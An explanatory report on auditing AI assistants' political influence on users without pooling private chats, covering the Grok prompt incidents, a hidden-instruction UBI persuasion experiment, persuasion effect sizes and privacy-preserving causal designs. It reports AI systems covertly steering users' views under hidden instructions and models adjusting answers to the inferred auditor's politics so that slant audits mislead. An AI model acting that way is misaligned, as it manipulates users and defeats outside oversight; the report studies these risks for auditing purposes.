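# Auditing AI influence on users without centralizing their private conversations

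## What is an audit of an assistant's influence, and why do it without collecting conversations?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, that answers people in conversation. The company that runs it, called the provider, shapes its behavior partly through training and partly through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Users normally don't see these instructions. In an influence audit, an outside auditor, such as a regulator, an academic or a contracted evaluator, tries to find out whether the assistant's behavior changes what users believe. This is a causal question, because the auditor must determine whether users would hold different opinions if the assistant had behaved differently.

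The best-known reason to audit an assistant's influence dates from May 2025, when Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on other subjects. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) described people on Musk's social network X who asked about video games, baseball or the renaming of a streaming service and received commentary on attacks against white farmers. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck got the same when she posted a photo from a dog show with the words "is this true?" xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and promised to publish its system prompts from then on. But in July 2025, after Grok had produced antisemitic posts, the software developer Simon Willison found that a line xAI blamed for them was missing from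 the history of its published prompts.

Grok's lapse was easy to catch because the replies were public and the topic came up everywhere. A subtler instruction would be much harder to notice in private conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an assistant with such an instruction. For eight weeks, it argued against each participant's earlier view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. It did so whenever there was a natural opening, but at most once per conversation. Suppose a commercial provider did the same and an auditor suspected it.

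### Two easier questions

An auditor could begin with the assistant's answers. In the summer of 2025, users complained that Grok had tilted to the right, and an expert consulted by Fortune (2025) pointed to a change in its system prompt. The New York Times later put 41 political questions from a survey organization to Grok under the successive prompts xAI had used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that more than half the answers had moved right by July 11, especially on government and the economy, while a business version that ran without those prompts was much more neutral. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times analysis quoted by FlowingData (2025). This kind of test, called a slant audit, is cheap and needs no users.

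It is also less reliable than it looks. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that language models shift their answers to suit the politics of whoever seems to be asking. When the prompt suggested a right-leaning user, the share of questions on which six models answered more like Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. The UBI assistant would be even harder to audit this way. It argued for the policy to opponents and against it to supporters, so an auditor who averaged its answers over many users would have found arguments on both sides. Velez and colleagues correctly point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the assistant writes, so outsiders can look for it there. But finding the instruction to persuade does not show how far opinions moved, and four in ten of the people who had the persuading version never saw UBI mentioned.

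Surveying users can measure their views, but it can't easily show whether the assistant influenced them. Musk has pitched Grok as an alternative to "woke" rivals, so if a survey found its users more conservative than ChatGPT's, the most likely reason would be that conservatives choose Grok. Surveying the same people over time doesn't solve this, because views on economic policy also change with the news and with people's own jobs.

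### Random assignment, standard error and power

Random assignment deals with both problems. Velez and colleagues randomly gave 1,422 people the persuading version and 1,738 people an unmodified one. Apart from chance differences, the two groups differ only in the assistant they used, so a later gap in their average opinions can be attributed to the assistant. That gap is the average effect. It is also an intent-to-treat effect, because it counts everyone who received a version, including people who read nothing about UBI. The same gap within one kind of person, such as those who already trusted the assistant, is a subgroup effect. Researchers usually divide these gaps by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely opinions spread in the sample, to compare results from different questionnaires.

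Every estimate carries some chance error, and the standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the study with a fresh draw of people. In the UBI experiment, the average effect was 0.034 SD with a standard error of 0.018, which leaves a plausible range from about zero to 0.07. If the true effect were exactly 0.034 SD, a study with that standard error would detect it only about six times in ten using the usual one-sided test. This chance of detecting a real effect is called statistical power. The seven weekly surveys in the same experiment, each with a single UBI question, showed no detectable effect. Halving a standard error takes roughly four times as many people. Noise added for privacy increases the standard error, and small effects are already hard to detect without it.

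### Who holds what

The provider knows which version of the assistant each user had and what it said to them, but does not know what a user thinks of UBI unless the user typed it. Users know their own opinions but usually not which version they had, and the auditor starts without either piece of information. Anthropic (2026), the company behind Claude, describes data on real-world AI use as "concentrated in a handful of labs". It says outside researchers must choose between analyses that the labs publish and public collections of chats that skew toward casual use.

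Velez and colleagues did not face this division because they ran the assistant, assigned participants at random and sent out the surveys themselves. They stored conversations and survey links in one university account on Amazon's cloud service and could read the transcripts on a dashboard. Their participants knew they might see persuasive material and had agreed to take part, whereas a commercial provider's users have given no such consent.

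An auditor can estimate the average effect without the conversations, knowing only which version of the assistant each person used and what their opinion was. Auditors want the conversations to learn how the version affected the opinion. Velez and colleagues used theirs to count how many people had encountered the UBI argument, and replayed earlier chats to predict who would give the assistant the most openings. An auditor without the transcripts can still learn that opinions moved, but will find it harder to say why they moved so little, or which exchanges moved them.

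"Without centralizing conversations" can mean three things. The weakest is that the auditor never sees raw conversations. Anthropic's pilot program met this standard. Three outside institutions designed studies of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations each. Anthropic's own tool sorted the conversations into categories, and the researchers saw only the categories and their percentages.

A stricter meaning is that nobody gains a new dataset linking users' conversations to their opinions. A provider under audit would fail this test if it surveyed its own users, linked their answers to its logs and gave the auditor only the averages. Even though the auditor saw no transcripts, the provider would then have a file of its users' political views.

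In the strictest sense, auditing without collecting conversations means that not even the provider can read them. This requires an assistant that is built differently, for example one that runs in a secure enclave. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that can prove which program it is running and hides the data from the machine's operator.

### What a pooled store exposes

Courts can order a company to hand over the chats it stores. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, The New York Times at first demanded 1.4 billion private ChatGPT conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The dispute narrowed to a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported. OpenAI offered to search the sample for conversations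 that involved the plaintiffs instead of producing all of it. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the offer, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision, as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reported on January 5. Stein also rejected the argument that handing over the logs would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) describes a March order for 88 million output logs.

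This was a supervised disclosure, and OpenAI masked identifying details and limited copying. Still, the people who wrote those messages had no part in the dispute, and a random sample included them regardless of what they had said. Masking can also be removed later. In separate lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a US federal judge ordered OpenAI to release related ChatGPT conversations with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

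Stored conversations face risks besides legal seizure. Thieves can break into a server. Whoever holds the data can use it in ways people did not expect. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. No court has ruled on that allegation. Conversations also reveal political views even when nobody asks for them, because anyone who reads the log can see the same cues that lead a model to adjust its answers. A store built for an influence audit would list users' opinions explicitly, so a reader would not have to infer them.

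Removing names does little to protect privacy. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) describes how the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney re-identified "anonymous" medical records by matching ZIP code, birth date and sex against voter registration data. Velez and colleagues recruited their participants from state voter files, so anyone who obtained the records of such a study, even without names, would know which files to match them against. Publishing only totals or averages is safer but can still reveal individual answers. If an auditor releases the average opinion of 500 users, and then the average for the same group without one of them, anyone can calculate that person's answer from the two averages.

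### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the standard defense against attacks on published results. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result only by a bounded factor. Analysts usually achieve this by adding enough random noise to the result to hide the biggest difference any one participant could make. One answer barely changes an average over a million people, so a large study needs little noise, while a small subgroup needs a lot.

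The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much one person's data can change the probability of a result. The maximum change is a factor of about 1.1 at an ε of 0.1, about 2.7 at 1, and almost 150 at 5. Smaller values mean more privacy and more noise. The guarantee covers a person's participation, not the study's conclusions. Karmitsa and colleagues give the example of a smoker whose insurance premium rises after research links smoking to disease, which happens whether or not that smoker was in the data. Similarly, a finding that the assistant moves opponents of UBI reveals something about every opponent, including those who took no part.

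Each release uses up some of the budget. Composition is the rule for calculating what *Differential Privacy* (Wood, Altman and colleagues, 2020) calls "the accumulation of risk across multiple analyses". In the simplest version, the budgets are added together, as *Locally Private Causal Inference for Randomized Experiments* (Ohnishi and Awan, 2023) explains. Seven weekly results about the same people, each with an ε of 1, have a total ε of 7, which raises the bounding factor from under 3 to more than 1,000. An auditor tracking opinions weekly must therefore accept either a weaker guarantee or noisier weekly figures.

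Privacy depends as much on who adds the noise as on how much they add. Under central privacy, a trusted party holds everyone's raw data and adds noise to what it publishes. This gives the most accurate results for a given ε, but *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, from the US standards agency NIST, notes that differential privacy offers no protection if someone hacks the server, because it covers only the output. For the same reason, it would not protect the raw data from a court order.

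Local privacy removes the trusted party by having each person's device add noise to its data before sending anything. For a yes-or-no question, the device can use randomized response, a survey technique decades older than differential privacy. At an ε of 1, it reports the true answer about 73 percent of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. A single report proves little about anyone, but the auditor can correct the total because the error rate is known. The total is still less accurate, since every report carries its own noise. NIST notes that Apple's local system for measuring emoji use gives useful results only for the most popular emojis. A shift of a few hundredths of a standard deviation is a much weaker signal than the use of a popular emoji.

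Distributed privacy is a compromise between the two. Each device adds a little noise to its report, and secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, shows the auditor only the sum of the noisy reports. According to *A glossary of differential privacy terms*, such schemes typically need much less noise than local privacy. However, they require more computation, and everyone has to trust that the protocol runs as described.

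For the UBI audit, central privacy could keep the auditor from seeing transcripts, but someone would still hold a record of each user's opinion and which version of the assistant that user had. Local and distributed privacy can avoid this because the opinion never leaves the user's device in readable form. Neither changes what the provider can read in its own logs, since adding noise to a survey answer doesn't remove the conversation from the provider's servers.

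## How large are the opinion shifts such an audit must detect?

The amount of privacy noise an audit can tolerate depends on the size of the effect it must detect. Experiments on AI persuasion have found effects that differ in size by a factor of ten or more, mainly because they put people in very different situations. Some researchers pay people to argue about politics with a model that is trying to change their minds. Others covertly slant a tool that people are using for something else, which usually produces smaller effects.

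### Paid conversations with a persuasive model

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The researchers told each model which side to argue, on issues drawn from a list of 707. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The conversations moved opinions an average of 9.4 points toward the model's side, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. If opinions on such a scale have a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, 9.4 points is 0.31 to 0.38 SD.

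Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in the message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. An auditor who measured volunteers' reactions to samples of an assistant's text would therefore probably underestimate how much the assistant shifts opinions in conversation.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point to the opinion shift. Telling the model to pack in facts and evidence raised the shift from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6. Two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, though the researchers believed they were the same size. So an ordinary model update can make an assistant more persuasive without any change to its system prompt that an auditor could find.

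More recent models do better still against human competition. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with championship debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, by about 5 points according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). They were also nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising real money for Save the Children.

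A chatbot that people find convincing doesn't always change what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a donation with an AI advisor or another person, or got no advice. They judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but donations did not differ across the three groups. Auditors therefore can't rely on people's ratings of an assistant's persuasiveness to measure its effect.

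### Opinions and actions

Surveys of opinion can also miss changes in behavior. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had models urge people to sign real British petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and facial recognition. To sign, participants had to open a separate web page and enter their name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in a first study of 8,000 people, and by 19.7 points in a second study of 9,950, which used newer models and prompts designed to produce action. In the second study, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 SD, less than half the shift that a persuasive conversation produced in the UBI experiment.

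The conditions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. These are too few data points to rule out a moderate link. With 15, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

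The better evidence of a real split is that opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Prompting the model with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures. A provider whose assistant mobilized one side's existing supporters could therefore look harmless in an audit of opinions.

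### Slant without a debate

People who use an assistant to draft text or look something up haven't agreed to take part in an argument. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell studied drafting in two experiments with 2,582 people, which Neuroscience News described in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether to abolish the death penalty or allow fracking, while a writing assistant suggested completions that favored one side.

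Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw slanted autocomplete suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's side, on a five-point scale, than people who had not seen them. In the UBI experiment, a shift of about that size came to 0.36 standard deviations. The autocomplete effect is probably of the same order, though the conversion depends on how divided people are over each issue.

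Reading a ready-made list of arguments shifted people's opinions less than the completions did. The researchers think writing a position down helps persuade the writer. But Science News reports that opinions also shifted among people who accepted none of the suggestions, so this can't be the only mechanism. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. About three-quarters of those who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced."

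A Yale team led by the sociologist Daniel Karell tested AI summaries that nobody had designed to persuade. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which had been told to write as a historian and teacher. Participants then gave their views on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate.

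Readers of the GPT-4o summaries gave answers 0.14 standard deviations (SD) more liberal than readers of Wikipedia. When the researchers had the model write from a liberal viewpoint, the gap grew to 0.28 SD, and a conservative viewpoint moved readers 0.13 SD the other way. All the summaries were factually accurate, so a fact-checker would not have flagged them.

The 0.14 SD result is the difference between reading a GPT-4o summary and reading Wikipedia, which has a viewpoint of its own. When the researchers divided readers by ideology, the standard GPT-4o summaries had no clear effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives. Either the effect was too small to detect in these smaller samples, or the average is partly due to chance. In *AI's hidden bias*, a press release on AlphaGalileo, Karell called the effects modest but said they "could compound" in people who often ask chatbots for facts.

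### Eight weeks of ordinary use

The UBI experiment is the closest test so far of whether small doses of AI influence add up. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, earning small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups.

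The persuasion group used an assistant with the hidden instruction for eight weeks, and 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant throughout. The other 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued forcefully against their view of UBI. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, and 2,566 people completed the final survey.

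The single conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 SD, about ten times the 0.034 SD shift from eight weeks of hidden persuasion. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical ballot measure. The single conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points, while the hidden instruction moved it by 1 point, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7. Differences between samples can't explain the gap, because both results come from the same pool of participants answering the same questions about the same policy. Weak models can't explain it either, because the same two models moved opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 SD when they argued directly about UBI in a separate test before the launch.

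Much of the gap exists because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4 percent of the persuasion group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested topics about money on the home page. By the end, 60 percent of the group had seen a mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

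UBI was also a favorable choice of subject because related topics come up relatively often. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations and everyday money and work topics in 4.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion.

Opinions shifted little even among people who encountered the argument. About half of those who answered the final survey had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Dividing the average effect by that share gives an estimate of 0.068 SD for the people reached, with a standard error of 0.035. This calculation assumes that the instruction affected opinions only through those conversations. If bare mentions of UBI also had an effect, the estimate is too high. The effect was most likely small because the assistant said so little about UBI. Sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54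 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversation.

Velez and colleagues also argue that having more persuasive conversations did not increase the effect, but their evidence for this is weaker than it seems. They ranked participants by how many chances to bring up UBI their earlier chats suggested. The top third then averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, yet the effect was no larger in the top third. If every conversation had shifted opinion equally, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, and the experiment was too small to detect such a difference. The weekly surveys also showed no growth in the effect, but most of the group had not seen UBI mentioned at all in the first five weeks, so there was little effect that could have grown.

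The table gives the main results from Velez and colleagues for different groups.

| Group | Shift toward the side argued (SD) |
|---|---|
| Hidden instruction, everyone | 0.034 |
| Opposed UBI beforehand; assistant argued for it | 0.057 |
| Supported UBI beforehand; assistant argued against it | 0.022 |
| Trusted the assistant beforehand | 0.060 |
| Did not trust it beforehand | 0.021 |
| Had a chat with an opening for UBI in the week before the survey | 0.059 |
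| Had such a chat in the 24 hours before the survey | 0.099 |
| People the argument reached (estimate) | 0.068 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

The gap between people who trusted the assistant and people who didn't could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Effects were also larger among the heaviest early users, but the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish most subgroups from one another.

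The assistant pushed opponents and supporters of UBI in opposite directions, so their shifts largely cancel in a simple average of support. Weighting the two shifts by group size leaves a net change of less than 0.01 SD, so an auditor who compared average support under the two versions would have found practically nothing. To detect the effect, the auditor must know what each person thought beforehand, which is one more sensitive fact to protect.

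Compared with people who had the ordinary assistant, the persuasion group rated theirs 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on seeming biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it just as much and sent about as many messages.

These shifts in how people saw the assistant were more than three times as large as the shift in their views on UBI, so asking users about bias might warn an auditor earlier than asking them about policy. That warning would be unreliable, though, because many people in the autocomplete experiments thought slanted suggestions were balanced.

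An AI may also persuade people less when they notice its bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and persuaded them less when they perceived it as politically biased.

### How long the shifts last

Part of an opinion shift may fade before an audit measures it. In their first 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again one month after they talked with GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 percent of the original shift remained. If an effect of 0.36 SD faded at that rate, about 0.13 to 0.15 SD would remain after a month.

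Velez and colleagues followed a smaller effect for longer in a pilot they ran before the UBI experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 SD. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, and over the following weeks it ranged from 0.06 to 0.08 SD. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero.

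Five weeks after the first measurement, 36 percent of the effect remained, which fits the British result well. However, the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, and between a third and a half of participants skipped any given survey.

It is unknown how long the UBI effect lasts. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the last one but dropped it because the effect was so small. People with a recent opening for UBI shifted more, as one would expect if the influence fades within days. But the researchers looked at this only after seeing the data, and the plausible range for the 24-hour group is 0.03 to 0.17 SD, so its true effect may be no larger than everyone else's.

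If shifts fade, an auditor who surveys users months after a suspicious change to an assistant could miss an effect that was substantial at the time. Continued exposure might sustain the effect, but no experiment here tested this for more than eight weeks.

### Do the paid experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that laboratory experiments probably overstate how much AI persuades people in everyday use, because chatbots are persuasive in long political conversations that they can't force users to have. Hackenburg and colleagues had raised the same doubt about their own 2025 results. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Tadepalli points out that if AI persuasion worked as well outside the laboratory, campaigns and intelligence agencies should already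 be using it to visible effect, and sees no evidence that they are.

That last argument is weaker for providers than for campaigns. A campaign has to find voters and pay to reach them. Including those costs, one estimate that Simon cites is $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI persuasion, against $100 for traditional methods. A provider already has its users' attention and needs only an occasion to raise the subject. Outsiders also cannot randomly vary a commercial assistant's behavior or link it to users' opinions, so a lack of visible effects is weak evidence against effects of a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

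The UBI result also comes from one restrained attempt. The instruction allowed only a sentence or two at a time, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive. Participants had used the assistant for only a month beforehand and knew they might see persuasive material, which could have made them more guarded. A less scrupulous provider could push harder, but users would then be more likely to notice.

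Other features of the design made persuasion easier. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it, paid people to keep chatting, and steered them toward economic topics. They expect even smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a major election.

More important, the experiment tested an assistant that raised a subject unprompted, not one that gave slanted answers to users' questions. The Yale study and the social media pilot tested slanted answers and found effects of 0.14 to 0.17 SD, several times larger than for UBI. The effect of such slant on a whole population depends on how many people ask about the subject. For a topic that millions of people look up, the UBI figure could be a serious underestimate.

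Velez and colleagues acknowledge that even average shifts this small "could matter in a close election." The Cornell researcher Mor Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip one. A hidden instruction that moved 1 percent of users would have to reach 2 million Pennsylvania voters to change that many minds. A very popular assistant might have that many users there, but the 1 percent estimate comes from a hypothetical vote on an unfamiliar policy, and its plausible range includes zero.

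Experiments with paid conversations measure how much an assistant can influence someone who engages with it at length. The UBI experiment measures the effect of one hidden instruction on everyone who received it, most of whom barely encountered the message. A regulator asking whether a provider has shifted public opinion needs the second kind of measurement, which is harder to obtain.

An audit should therefore be able to detect effects from about 0.03 SD, for a hidden instruction spread across all users, to about 0.4 SD, for a direct persuasive conversation. Slanted answers on subjects that users raise themselves fall in between, at roughly 0.1 to 0.3 SD. The smallest effects will determine how many people the audit needs, because even without privacy noise, detecting 0.03 SD takes nearly 180 times as many people as detecting 0.4 SD.

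## What must vary for an audit to show cause?

An audit precise enough to detect a shift of 0.03 SD will also detect many differences that the assistant did not cause. Suppose an assistant has no effect on anyone's views, and an auditor compares people who often ask it about money and work with people who rarely do. People who fear losing their jobs ask more often, and they also support UBI more. Say they average 60 on a 100-point scale, against 40 for everyone else. If 70 percent of the frequent askers and 30 percent of the rare askers fear for their jobs, the two groups average 54 and 46.

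With a standard deviation of 25 points, that 8-point gap is about 0.3 SD, roughly ten times the effect in the UBI experiment. The comparison can even show the wrong direction. If the assistant had moved the frequent askers 1 point against UBI, the auditor would still see them 7 points more in favor.

Privacy methods don't correct the bias that comes from comparing groups that weren't divided at random. An auditor could encrypt every answer and add noise to the total, and with more users the estimate would still converge on the wrong number. *Federated Experiment Design under Distributed Differential Privacy* (Chen, Cormode and colleagues, 2023) shows how to estimate an average effect from noisy sums without seeing any individual's answer. The procedure begins after the provider has randomly divided users into a group that gets a new feature and a group that doesn't. The result is causal only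 because of that random division.

The auditor could instead compare people who are equally afraid of losing their jobs, and in this example the gap would disappear. But the auditor would have to know about that fear and every other trait that affects both what people ask and what they think. Each trait is another sensitive fact to collect, and the auditor can never be sure the list is complete.

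### Where the difference can come from

The assistant's behavior therefore has to differ between users, or change over time, for a reason unrelated to users' opinions. An auditor can get this variation in five ways.

| Source of the difference | Who must cooperate | What the comparison measures | Private data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider randomizes versions | Provider; users who answer a survey | Effect of one version against another on real users | Version and opinion |
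| Auditor runs its own assistant | Volunteers; a supplier of the model | Effect of a behavior the auditor chose, on volunteers | Version and opinion, though the auditor also ends up holding the conversations |
| Users switch a feature in their own accounts | Volunteers | Effect of that feature on answers, or on opinions if the auditor surveys them | Answers to set questions, plus any survey |
| Auditor encourages random people to use an assistant | Volunteers | Effect of using it, among people who respond to the encouragement | Encouragement, use and opinion |
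| Provider releases a change to some users first | Nobody, if the dates and places are public | Effect of the change on those who got it early | Opinions before and after, by group |

A provider can run the most realistic test, because it controls the real assistant and can vary it for millions of people without recruiting anyone. It can randomly assign users to one of two models or system prompts, or withhold a change from a small share of users and compare them with everyone else. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that social media platforms routinely run large experiments but seldom disclose them, and that joint studies with academics are rare and highly selective. An auditor without the legal power to demand such a test depends on the provider's goodwill.

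The provider also influences which versions the auditor compares. If both versions contain the same hidden instruction, both groups of users shift in the same way and the auditor finds no difference. The same thing happens if the held-back group misses only the latest update but the instruction arrived a year earlier. Randomization can't solve this problem, so the auditor needs some other reason to believe that the comparison version has no hidden instruction.

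Velez and colleagues wrote the hidden instruction themselves and ran two existing models through Amazon's cloud service. To make their assistant feel familiar, they asked people who already used AI to bring a "handoff document" of preferences and history from their usual assistant. They then sorted participants into blocks of 20 people with similar views on universal basic income, trust in the assistant and levels of activity, and randomized within each block. This keeps the experimental groups similar even when the sample is fairly small.

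An experiment like this shows what such an instruction can do, but not whether ChatGPT or Grok has one. The volunteers also differed from voters in the three states. About 16 percent were registered Republicans, compared with 31 percent of voters, and 83 percent had voted in 2024, compared with 72 percent.

An auditor who runs the assistant must also decide what to compare it with. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants researched topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or an internet search. If a chatbot matches search in such a test, it changed people's beliefs about as much as searching would have, which may still be a considerable change.

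### Switching memory on and off in real accounts

Users can vary some of an assistant's behavior themselves. For example, ChatGPT's memory feature carries details from earlier conversations into later answers, and users can turn it off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how a Princeton team used that setting in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections.

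The team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each installed a browser extension that put the researchers' questions to ChatGPT through the person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to Republicans). The judges were not told which answers had used memory.

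ChatGPT's answers to the same question can vary in slant even with memory off. So the team measured how far memory-on answers differed from memory-off ones, then subtracted the difference expected by chance between answers in the same setting. The remainder was 0.12 SD, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 SD toward the user's own party. The team calls these figures preliminary.

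The judges found only two outright endorsements among 576 answers to voting questions, both with memory on. One went to a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy. ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the answer scored −3, compared with 0 when memory was off.

These are standard deviations of answers, not of opinions, so they aren't comparable with the 0.034 SD from the UBI experiment. The audit does not show that anyone changed their mind, or how often people ask such questions on their own. But it is more realistic than querying a model through a developer interface, because each person's real history shaped the answers.

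Participants also read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part. That is good for privacy, but it could bias the result slightly if people hid the passages where ChatGPT had drawn most on their personal details.

The method can test only what a provider lets users change. ChatGPT has no setting that turns off its system prompt, and even with memory off, the model often has access to a user's full name and approximate location.

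To measure opinions, researchers would have to assign memory at random to different people and then ask what they believe. An experiment described in the Social Science Prediction Platform's *AI Memory, Confirmation Bias, and Polarization* comes close. A thousand Americans discussed President Trump's economic and trade policies with an AI interviewer, then predicted, for money, whether his approval on those topics would rise or fall. The experiment randomly let some people consult an assistant with access to their interview, let others consult one without access, and gave the rest no assistant. The researchers measure how people update their beliefs and what the assistant predicts.

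### Encouragement and the Wald ratio

Auditors can't force people to use an assistant, but they can offer a random group a payment or a free subscription. Some people will ignore the offer, and others will use the assistant without one. Comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't therefore gives the effect of the offer, which is an intent-to-treat effect. To estimate the effect of actually using the assistant, the auditor calculates the Wald ratio:

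Wald ratio = effect of assignment on opinion ÷ effect of assignment on exposure

Suppose the offer raises the share of people who use the assistant from 30 to 50 percent and moves average opinion by 0.02 standard deviations. If the offer affected only the extra 20 percent, whom statisticians call compliers, their opinions must have moved by an average of 0.1 standard deviations, because a fifth of 0.1 is 0.02.

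The estimate for people whom the UBI argument reached is a ratio of this kind, with a 51-point rise in exposure as the divisor. Dividing by about a half roughly doubles both the effect and its standard error, so it can't make a doubtful effect more certain. The estimate also requires more private data, because someone has to check the conversations to see who encountered the argument.

The Wald ratio is valid only if the assignment is random and changes exposure. It also depends on two assumptions that are harder to check. One, the exclusion restriction, is that assignment affects opinions only through exposure. *A Two-stage Inference Procedure for Sample Local Average Treatment Effects* (2024) illustrates it with a 2001 experiment in which community groups went door to door encouraging people to vote. The canvassers could not have influenced anyone they never reached. The assumption is less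 safe for a free Grok subscription, since the gift itself might improve people's opinion of Musk before they use it.

The other assumption, monotonicity, is that the encouragement doesn't deter anyone from doing what it encourages. It held in the canvassing experiment because canvassers didn't visit anyone in the control group. It may not hold for letters and offers. *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity* (2026) concludes that official letters about voting and ballot secrecy probably encouraged some people to vote and discouraged others.

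Even a few discouraged people can distort the ratio badly. Suppose an offer gets 20 percent of people to start using an assistant that moves their opinions by 0.1 SD. The offer also annoys another 5 percent into quitting the assistant, which would have moved their opinions by 0.3 SD. The offer then raises use by 15 percentage points but moves average opinion by only 0.005 SD. Dividing the change in opinion by the change in use gives 0.03 SD, well below the true effect in either group.

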